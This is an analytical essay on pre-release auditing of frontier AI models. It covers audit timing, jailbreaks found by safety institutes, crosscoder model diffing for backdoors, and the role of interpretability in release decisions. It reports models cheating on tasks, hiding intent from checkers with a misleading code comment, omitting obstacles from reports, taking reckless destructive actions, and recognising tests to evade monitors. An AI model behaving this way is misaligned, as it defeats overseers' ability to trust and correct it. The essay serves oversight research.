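The 22 days from first access to launch allowed one round of finding a fault, fixing it and testing again. The fault was that the model rarely refused to help users evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and adds separate classifiers to block them. With the classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a version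 that refused every request. If SecureBio's final report had identified another fault in that second version, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it before launch.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The jailbreak worked on cyberattack requests in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. The institute could not test that configuration properly before launch.

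The safeguards may have been sound, but to check them the institute needed the final version and enough time to attack it again. Faster searching would not have helped, because the institute had found the fault in less than a working day. If interpretability agents found a hidden goal within hours, and the developer then retrained the model and launched it without another audit, the agents' users would be in the same position.

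Let c be the days needed for one complete check, f the days needed for a fix, and r the number of faults that auditors find one after another. The audit then takes

A = (r + 1)c + rf

Suppose agents can search a model in two days and ten experts then need eight working days to review the reports, the estimate for 300 reports at the speed of MechEvalAgent's human reviewers. Allowing for a weekend, c is about 12 days. If each fix takes seven days, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra, the whole process takes 12 days for a model with no faults, 31 days for one fault, and 50 days for two. The 22 days SecureBio had would be enough for a model with no faults but not for a model with one, although 31 days is shorter than five of OpenAI's six release gaps. Seven days is probably too short for fixing a hidden goal, because removing one might take much more retraining than restoring a missing refusal.

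More time before launch doesn't help when auditors lack the right access or a measurement that works. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. It tried to estimate how long humans take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

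METR was partly reassured that it could see the misbehaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably be visible too. It would worry more about a later model that showed less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade monitoring. METR says a traditional evaluation before launch can't determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An extra month with the same access would therefore not resolve the question.

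Building a test can also take longer than the gap between model releases. The UK institute spent five months on a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to beat, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours. Five months is almost three times OpenAI's median gap between releases. A collection of models with planted flaws could become outdated just as quickly if new models were much better at hiding their flaws.

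### Which audits have to start again

How soon an audit becomes outdated depends on what the auditors examined, and tests of safeguards become outdated soonest. SecureBio's versions of GPT-6.2 Astra all shared one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, but ranged from refusing nothing to refusing everything. Auditors therefore have to repeat tests of refusals or jailbreaks whenever the developer changes the safeguards, even if the weights stay the same.

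Interpretability has an advantage here because its findings are about the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two releases as the same model with different levels of safeguards. They need separate jailbreak tests, but one search for hidden goals in the underlying model could cover both if the safeguards are outside the weights. Further training changes the weights, so auditors then have to repeat the search unless they can show, by comparing the model before and after training, that the old result still applies.

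Some audit work can start long before there is a final model. Apollo Research will use training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened to try to establish whether training gave the model a reason to subvert its developers. METR and Goodfire will also study training runs. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, auditing during training saves time and also covers dangers that occur before the model is finished.

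Other audits examine the company, so they need not follow its release schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies on their most capable internal models, their use of AI and their monitoring. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release. Transluce's review of OpenAI's evaluations should stay useful as long as OpenAI keeps using those evaluations.

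Outsiders can also check a developer's method instead of repeating its experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI tested how dangerous the model would become if someone deliberately trained it to do harm. Few outside groups could have run that experiment, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's approach and results, and OpenAI changed the approach in response. Assessors could review an interpretability method in the same way before the model it will be used to audit exists.

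Starting during training could let a long audit fit into a short gap between releases. If an audit takes twelve weeks and ten of them can run alongside training, only the last two weeks delay the launch. This saves less time if the auditors find a problem during training, because the developer will then change the training and some of the earlier results will no longer apply. In the last two weeks, when they have the least time, the auditors also have to check whatever changed in the final stage of training.

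Overlapping audits also need more auditors. OpenAI releases a model every 56 days on average, so a group that began a four-month audit with each release would need an average of 2.2 teams working at any time. With teams the size of Apollo Research's, that is about 13 people for one developer. Auditing Anthropic's and Google's models in the same way would bring the total closer to 40.

### Whether the number of releases exaggerates the problem

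Many releases are small updates or cheaper models related to an existing one. OpenAI trained two of its September models with methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a mid-range model that performs almost as well as the existing Opus 4.8 but is much worse at cyberattacks than Anthropic's Opus models of the time. Auditors looking for dangers that come only with greater ability could reasonably concentrate on the most capable model in each family.

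Even successive flagship models can be similar. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task. The two models performed similarly on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic said Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures. If full audits were needed only for new generations, auditors would have had thirteen months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, enough time for three audits as long as Apollo Research's.

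The count of releases does overstate how many full audits are necessary, but nobody can tell from a version number which updates are safe to treat as small. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports several changes for the worse since GPT-6 Astra. The new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Its resistance to jailbreaks got worse too, and OpenAI had to adjust which requests the model refuses.

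These changes matter more to an auditor than five points on a test of office work, because they affect how much anyone can rely on the other evidence about the model. A search for new capabilities would also miss changes like these.

A sensible compromise would be a full audit for each new generation of models and a short check, like SecureBio's 18-day check, for every update in between. This would work only if the short check could trigger a full audit and the developer were willing to wait for it. Under a rule based on version numbers alone, GPT-6.2 Astra would have received only the short check, even though it was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for the ability to speed up AI research.

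## Reusing an audit on the next model by comparing the two

A developer that releases an update every few weeks could audit each one much faster if most of the last audit still applied. Auditors would compare the internals of the old and new models, study what had changed, and keep their earlier conclusions about the rest. The work in an audit would then depend on the size of the update rather than the size of the model. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers which lines of code changed between two versions.

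*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team that proposed it in 2018 as a way to make safety audits easier. There is some reason to expect it to work. Developers often update a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. The paper cites evidence that a model keeps most of its internal structure through fine-tuning.

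The two models are hard to match because they may represent the same concept along different directions or have activations of different lengths. An auditor may therefore learn nothing by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to give both models a common list of features.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Researchers run the same text through both and record one activation from each, x from the old model and y from the new one. The crosscoder reads both activations and assigns every feature a strength f, which is zero for nearly all of them. It then rebuilds each activation from the same strengths:

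x̂ = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

ŷ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

These formulas leave out constant offsets. Each feature has one strength but two directions, u and v, called decoder vectors. A concept therefore counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same text, even if the models represent it along different directions.

Training adjusts the crosscoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

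loss = |x − x̂|² + |y − ŷ|² + Σ fᵢ(|uᵢ| + |vᵢ|)

The first two terms penalise bad reconstructions. The last is the sparsity term, which multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, and so favours few active features and short vectors. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, its u adds to the penalty without improving anything, and training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort features by the relative decoder norm:

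R = |v| / (|u| + |v|)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 means only the new model does, and a value near 0 means only the old one does.

Here is an example with two numbers per activation and decoder vectors chosen for easy arithmetic. On some sentence, the old model's activation is (3, 0.4) and the new model's is (3, 1). Two features are active:

| Feature | Strength f | Old model's vector u | New model's vector v | R |
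|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| "This is a test" | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The crosscoder rebuilds the new model's activation exactly, as (3, 1). It rebuilds the old model's as (3, 0), which is off by 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16. The sparsity term is 3 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 7, and the loss is 7.16. An auditor reading the last column would skip the French-text feature and investigate why the new model has started to recognise tests.

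### How much is left to read

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and the rest shared by both.

At ten minutes a feature, ten people would need about eight years to read all one million features, but a little over nine working days to read 4,500.

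However, reading the features specific to one model may not tell the auditors much. Lindsey and colleagues picked out some striking examples by hand but could not readily interpret most of these features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated concepts.

An auditor would also want to read the few thousand shared features whose two decoder vectors pointed in unrelated or even opposing directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way here, but they did not investigate. Reading these features too might nearly double the work.

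### Features that only look new

The worked example contains a mistake that also occurs in real crosscoders. The old model represented "this is a test" with a strength of 0.4, but the crosscoder recorded nothing. Changing u to (0, 0.4) would remove the error of 0.16 but add 0.4 to the sparsity term, raising the loss from 7.16 to 7.4, so training leaves u at zero. The feature then gets an R of 1, as if it were entirely new, when a fair value would be 1/1.4, or 0.71.

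Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They also describe latent decoupling, a related fault in which the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature for the new model and different features for the old one. In the simplest case, a shared feature splits into two, one for each model. The shared feature adds f(|u| + |v|) to the sparsity term, while the separate ones add f|u| and f|v|, for the same total. Nothing in the loss discourages the split, so one old concept can appear to have been removed from the old model and added to the new one.

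Minder and colleagues measured how common these faults are by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A crosscoder with the original loss found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat version. When the team checked each one against the base model, most also helped to explain that model's activations, so they were not new to the chat version.

They fixed this by removing the penalty on vector length. Instead, the crosscoder uses a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features per text by choosing the strongest across a batch of texts and setting the rest to zero. The crosscoder is no longer penalized for keeping a weak vector for the old model, and splitting a concept in two uses up two of the limited places. With this rule, most of the features that looked new were new. Later work has also adopted it, including *Understanding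 On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how one model learns from another.

False novelty mainly wastes an auditor's time, but a change the crosscoder misses entirely is more dangerous. To measure how much the crosscoder missed, Minder and colleagues added its features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Using every feature closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. The rest of the gap came from what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, so an auditor who read every feature would still not have seen it.

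The repaired crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different situations. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, so the feature may look new. They recommend treating every feature that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis to test.

### Tests on planted changes

Diffing works very well on models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 such models, trained for example on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random web text, without using a crosscoder. The average difference was enough to reveal the subject of the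 training. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model started writing about that subject unprompted.

An interpretability agent with these results and five prompts for the two models identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training mostly removed its trace. A developer's update is usually much closer to broad training, so an agent auditing one would probably succeed far less than 91% of the time.

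Comparing the two models' predictions seems more reliable than comparing their activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same ordinary text and recorded which next tokens the fine-tuned model favoured more than the original did. The tokens that came up most often hinted at what the model had learned. For instance, a model trained on documents about cakes may slightly favour the word "cake" in texts about something else. The method beat activation differences at every level of mixing they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part narrow training data. On models with many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to roughly a third of them. That would give an auditor a useful start, but an audit using only this pass would miss most of the biases.

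A newer study, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), tested several methods on versions of a small open model with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a certain trigger switches on. It measured how high each method ranked a word naming the behaviour. The best method compared the models' weights directly and put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would have to recognise the word in the list without knowing what to look for. Every method failed against at least one deliberate attempt to hide a backdoor.

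Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had picked up the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Earlier tests of diffing mostly lacked such controls, and an audit without them could lead a developer to hold back a harmless update.

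### When the next model is built differently

Fine-tuning is the easy case, because the two models start with the same weights. A new generation may have a different architecture and a base model trained from scratch. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model of the same size from Alibaba, and an open OpenAI model with one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

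An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and fixed the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. On artificial data with 102 known differences, this variant found more of them than the standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false alarms too. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where a missed difference does more harm than a false alarm.

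On the real models, the method found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully about Tiananmen Square. In the OpenAI model, the method found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known about. This is the best evidence so far that comparing models with different architectures can find differences nobody was looking for.

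But most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied between training runs. The broad feature for party alignment appeared in all five runs, one for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and narrower features on topics such as Taiwan appeared in two or three. Repeating the training helps, and the runs can happen at the same time. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a feature and the runs are independent, all five miss it 8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a feature that no run can represent.

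Jiralerspong and Bricken offer the method as a first screen before other tests. In early trials, it had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, so auditors may need one tool for fine-tuned updates and another for new model generations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is a variant designed for narrow fine-tuning.

Matching may also be least reliable where auditors most want to use it. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. Some features that counted as shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. An auditor who reused the old model's explanation of such a feature for the new model could easily be wrong.

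Other researchers try to carry existing explanations over to new models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a sparse autoencoder trained on a model before fine-tuning and continue training it on the fine-tuned version to see which features change. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one set of features for models from several families, partly to avoid relabelling features for every model. It demonstrates shared features only for the models tested. An explanation that carries over still describes what a feature responds to, not what the new model does with it.

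Comparing the two models could save little time if the next one is a completely new base model, because too many of its features might have no match in the old one. If half the features are new, auditors have to read half a million instead of 4,500. Diffing therefore works best as a short check on updates, with a full audit for each new generation.

### Flaws that the comparison leaves out

A comparison between two models does not reveal a flaw they share, so a diff audit can be no better than the last full audit. In the earlier example, a clean report from a weak audit lowered the chance of a hidden goal only from 10% to 8.6%. If a perfect comparison with the next model then found no changes, the chance would still be 8.6%. Even after ten such comparisons in a row, the auditors would know nothing more about the original model.

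Auditors would therefore have to re-examine the shared part whenever their methods improved, since a better method might find what the old one had missed. They would also have to re-examine it when the model became more capable, because a stronger successor could use a feature that recognises tests to hide a dangerous skill, even if the weaker model did nothing with it.

Comparing two models also requires access to both. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) followed four commercial models through repeated fairness audits. By the second audit, three of the four were no longer available under the same name or through the same kind of access. An outside auditor who planned to compare the models' internals would need the developer to keep the old weights and grant access to them.

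Auditors without access to the weights can still compare the two models' answers. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of responses to the same prompts and proposes how the two models differ. On many measures, it did as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Comparing internals may therefore add little for differences visible in ordinary use. The case for it depends on differences that do not show in the answers, which are harder to test for.

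Anthropic has used diffing in its own safety work. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the system card, a report published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, used diffing to track how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training. That work compared stages of one model's training to answer a specific question. It did not carry an earlier model's audit over to a new release.

### How small misses add up

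Even a good comparison misses something, and the misses accumulate when each audit relies on the one before. Imagine that every release brings one new problem and that the comparison misses 5% of new problems. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one over six releases is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Six releases take less than a year at OpenAI's recent pace. The result depends heavily on the miss rate, which nobody has measured for real updates:

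| Problems missed at each release | After 2 releases | After 6 releases | After 12 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 20% | 36% | 74% | 93% |

At the two-thirds miss rate that Kocher and colleagues found for hidden biases, at least one miss in six releases would be almost certain.

A missed flaw also becomes harder to find. If the comparison overlooks a flaw in the second release and the third release inherits it, comparing those two releases won't reveal it. The flaw stays undetected until someone does another full audit.

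Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing each release with the last model that received a full audit, rather than with the release just before it. A flaw introduced in the second release would still count as a difference in the third, fourth and fifth, giving auditors several chances to notice it. These chances are not independent, since a method that missed the flaw once may miss it again for the same reason. The list of differences also gets longer with every release, which uses up some of the time saved. A full audit every few releases limits both problems.

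### What would have to be validated first

Before a comparison could replace a full audit, researchers would have to show how often it misses a new problem. To keep the chance of any miss over six releases below 5%, the miss rate at each release has to be below about 0.85%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 351 independent test cases with no misses. Each case needs a pair of models whose differences researchers know, and agents could prepare many pairs at once. Researchers would have to plant the flaw as one part of a broad update, because narrow training is too easy to detect. Each pair would also need a control with a similar update but no flaw.

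Researchers would also have to check that conclusions about the unchanged part still hold. New training could combine two old, harmless features into a harmful behaviour, and a list of new features might not include either of them. Researchers could test for this directly by also running a full audit on the new model and counting the problems that only the full audit finds. This test requires pairs of successive releases, and one developer produces only six or seven pairs a year. Saved copies from different stages of training could provide more pairs sooner, although they would resemble one another more than two releases do.

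Past updates with known problems would be an easy first test of diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing might have flagged the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users too much. OpenAI could test this by having agents compare the versions from before and after the update, if it can find any agents whose training data didn't cover the episode.

This work shortens each audit (A) but lengthens validation (V). If the window is short, a developer might do better to finish validating the full audit first.

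### How much time a comparison could save

None of these studies measured how much calendar time diffing saves, but the earlier estimate of audit length gives a rough idea. It allowed 12 days for a complete check, ten of them for reviewing 300 reports, and another seven days for each fix. If a comparison cut the 300 reports to 30, ten experts could review them in a day. The check would then take four days, including the same two days for the agents' search and a guess of one day for training the crosscoder.

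| Faults found one after another | Full check every time | Comparison every time | Full check first, comparison after each fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | 4 days | 12 days |
| One | 31 days | 15 days | 23 days |
| Two | 50 days | 26 days | 34 days |

If every audit compared the new model with the previous one, the work on a model with one fault would fit into the 22 days that SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra. The overall saving is smaller than the drop from 12 days to four suggests, because the fixes take as long as before.

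The approach in the last column would be easier to justify today. The new model gets its own full audit, so the result doesn't depend on what auditors concluded about an earlier release. The comparison covers only the fix, which is usually the kind of training where diffing has worked best: short, with a known purpose. Auditors would look for anything the fix changed besides the fault, and for signs that the model had only learned to hide the fault.

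## What evidence decides a model release today

A faster audit leads to an earlier release decision only if the people making the decision act on the result. For most models, those people are the developer's executives.

### Who has to be convinced

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

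Anthropic's chief executive made the final decision on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares the companies' policies from that year, notes that Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Google DeepMind left approval of its response plans to internal councils.

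Outside assessors can report problems, but the developer decides whether to release the model. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce should learn in early 2027 how evaluation results inform OpenAI's release decisions, which suggests that outsiders know little about this so far. A government can overrule a developer, as the US government did in June 2026.

Release decisions today rely mostly on evidence about behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three approaches: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Interpretability is not one of the three. Behavioural tests can stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had poor results on honesty and on staying within authorised limits.

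### Interpretability's record at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported interpretability findings in its system cards since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, it used interpretability to follow up on a case of deception by omission.

Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 in early 2026 went further, using sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to an answer) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) as well as the plain-language readings. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the readings of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario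 designed to manipulate me". In ten of the 16 evaluations Anthropic ran, the readings showed that the model recognized the test more than 5% of the time. In most, its written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, much as Nanda suggests. In Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. Anthropic called that result moderately concerning and released the model in April.

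Claude Mythos Preview's instructions prohibited macros and Python scripts, but the model used Python anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used no macro. Its written reasoning did not mention a checker. According to The Decoder, the interpretability readings described the line as a signal to "potential checkers" and a trick to hide intent. The misleading line was visible in the code, so the readings added only the motive.

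Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model internally represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

| Model | What the internals suggested | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Signs of test recognition emerged during training | Released it |
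| Opus 4.6 | The model often recognised tests without saying so | Released it |
| Mythos Preview | It tried to fool a possible checker | Limited it to selected partners because of its hacking ability |
| Opus 4.7 | Deception rose when researchers suppressed test recognition | Released it |
| Mythos 5 | It knew that some of its actions were transgressive | Released Fable 5 to the public |

In all five cases, the finding seems to have accompanied the release decision without changing it. Even the restriction on Mythos Preview had a different cause. Findings may have influenced the models before the release decision, as with the Russian replies, but outsiders can trace little of that influence from system cards.

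Other evidence did change Anthropic's published assessment. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because it was more uncertain after disclosing that some of its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

Some verdicts rest largely on comparison with an earlier model, which, like a diff audit, carries over any mistake in the assessment of that model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated a very low alignment risk. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic was no longer willing to call the risk from Fable's successor "very low".

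*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated how often Opus 4.8 recognised tests. It also argues that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may have reflected shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but does not conclude that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

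### Where interpretability fits in a safety case

A safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to a decision, whereas a system card can report a worrying finding without saying what should follow from it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as deployment. The developer has to show why going ahead is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

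A simplified case for continuing a training run might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk that this model attacks outside systems during training is acceptably low |
| Argument | It rarely tries, the sandbox stops most attempts, and monitors catch the others in time to pause the run |
| Evidence | Behavioural tests, attempts to break out of the sandbox, and the monitors' record on staged attacks |

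OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review the document, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each should have a veto. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

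The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

Interpretability could most easily contribute to such a case when a developer investigates an incident. OpenAI's guidelines call for finding the root cause, and a clue from the model's internals only has to be worth checking to help with that.

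It could also support the argument that the model "rarely tries" by showing how far to trust behavioural tests. Let m be the share of test cases in which a model misbehaves and a the share in which it recognises the test. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and those cases are otherwise like the rest, its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is

m / (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test cases, and only in cases it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 16% of the cases, the corrected rate is about 1.2%, which would hardly change a decision. If it recognises half, roughly the share GPT-6 Astra recognised, the corrected rate is 2%. If it recognises 95%, the corrected rate is 20%, and the original result means very little.

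Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was checking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Measuring test recognition is therefore not enough to correct the result. Researchers also need to know how recognition changes behaviour, which they can study by suppressing it and running the test again.

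OpenAI's guidelines come close to creating a gate. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Whether a run is blocked could then depend on how test recognition is measured. With a hypothetical threshold of 5%, Opus 4.6 would have failed ten of Anthropic's 16 evaluations if judged by the plain-language readings, but passed most of them if judged by its written reasoning.

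A manager would be right to hesitate before vetoing a run on those readings alone. The Decoder reports that they are about 64% accurate for general topics and 24% for specific details such as quotations and numbers. "This is a test" is closer to a general topic, but the method's average accuracy does not measure how often it reports that a model recognized a test when the model did not.

For the finding to support a decision, researchers would need to measure that false-alarm rate, and the developer would need to specify in advance which result would stop the run. Other people should also be able to repeat the analysis. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable interpretability claims. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, wants decisions about AI development to rest on evidence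 that people outside the companies can examine. Anthropic has released tools that translate some open models' activations into plain language, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't repeat the audit of a Claude model without access to its activations.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's list a great improvement but doubts that completing every document on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it.

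### What governments ask for

In June 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, complained that nobody knew what a developer had to show to release a model. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that President Trump's officially voluntary testing programme, created by executive order, worked as compulsory licensing in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, and OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 to only a small set of US companies. Ball thought the government would keep refusing wider releases until it had a standard, and he could find no date for one.

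The refusals did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and by 24 July Anthropic was calling Fable 5 its most capable general-access model. Agreeing on evidence remained a problem. In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend these standards to be used to license or approve models, and that there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent evaluation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

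Existing laws leave the choice of evidence largely to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under both laws. Neither law requires interpretability findings, although the AI Act's wording could cover them if the methods become good enough to count as state of the art. The United Kingdom has no law specifically for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers.

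Official rules usually take much longer to write than new models take to arrive. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Experts then took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, to write the voluntary code of practice that explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply. At its recent pace, OpenAI releases about five models in nine months. In May 2023, the Commission had also asked European standards bodies to deliver technical standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline.

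### Slow institutions or weak evidence

Ball's account supports the view that institutions are the main cause of delay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, was reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Mythos. Officials fired its new head within days of hiring him. A better interpretability method would not have helped much if the people who should judge it were not allowed to work.

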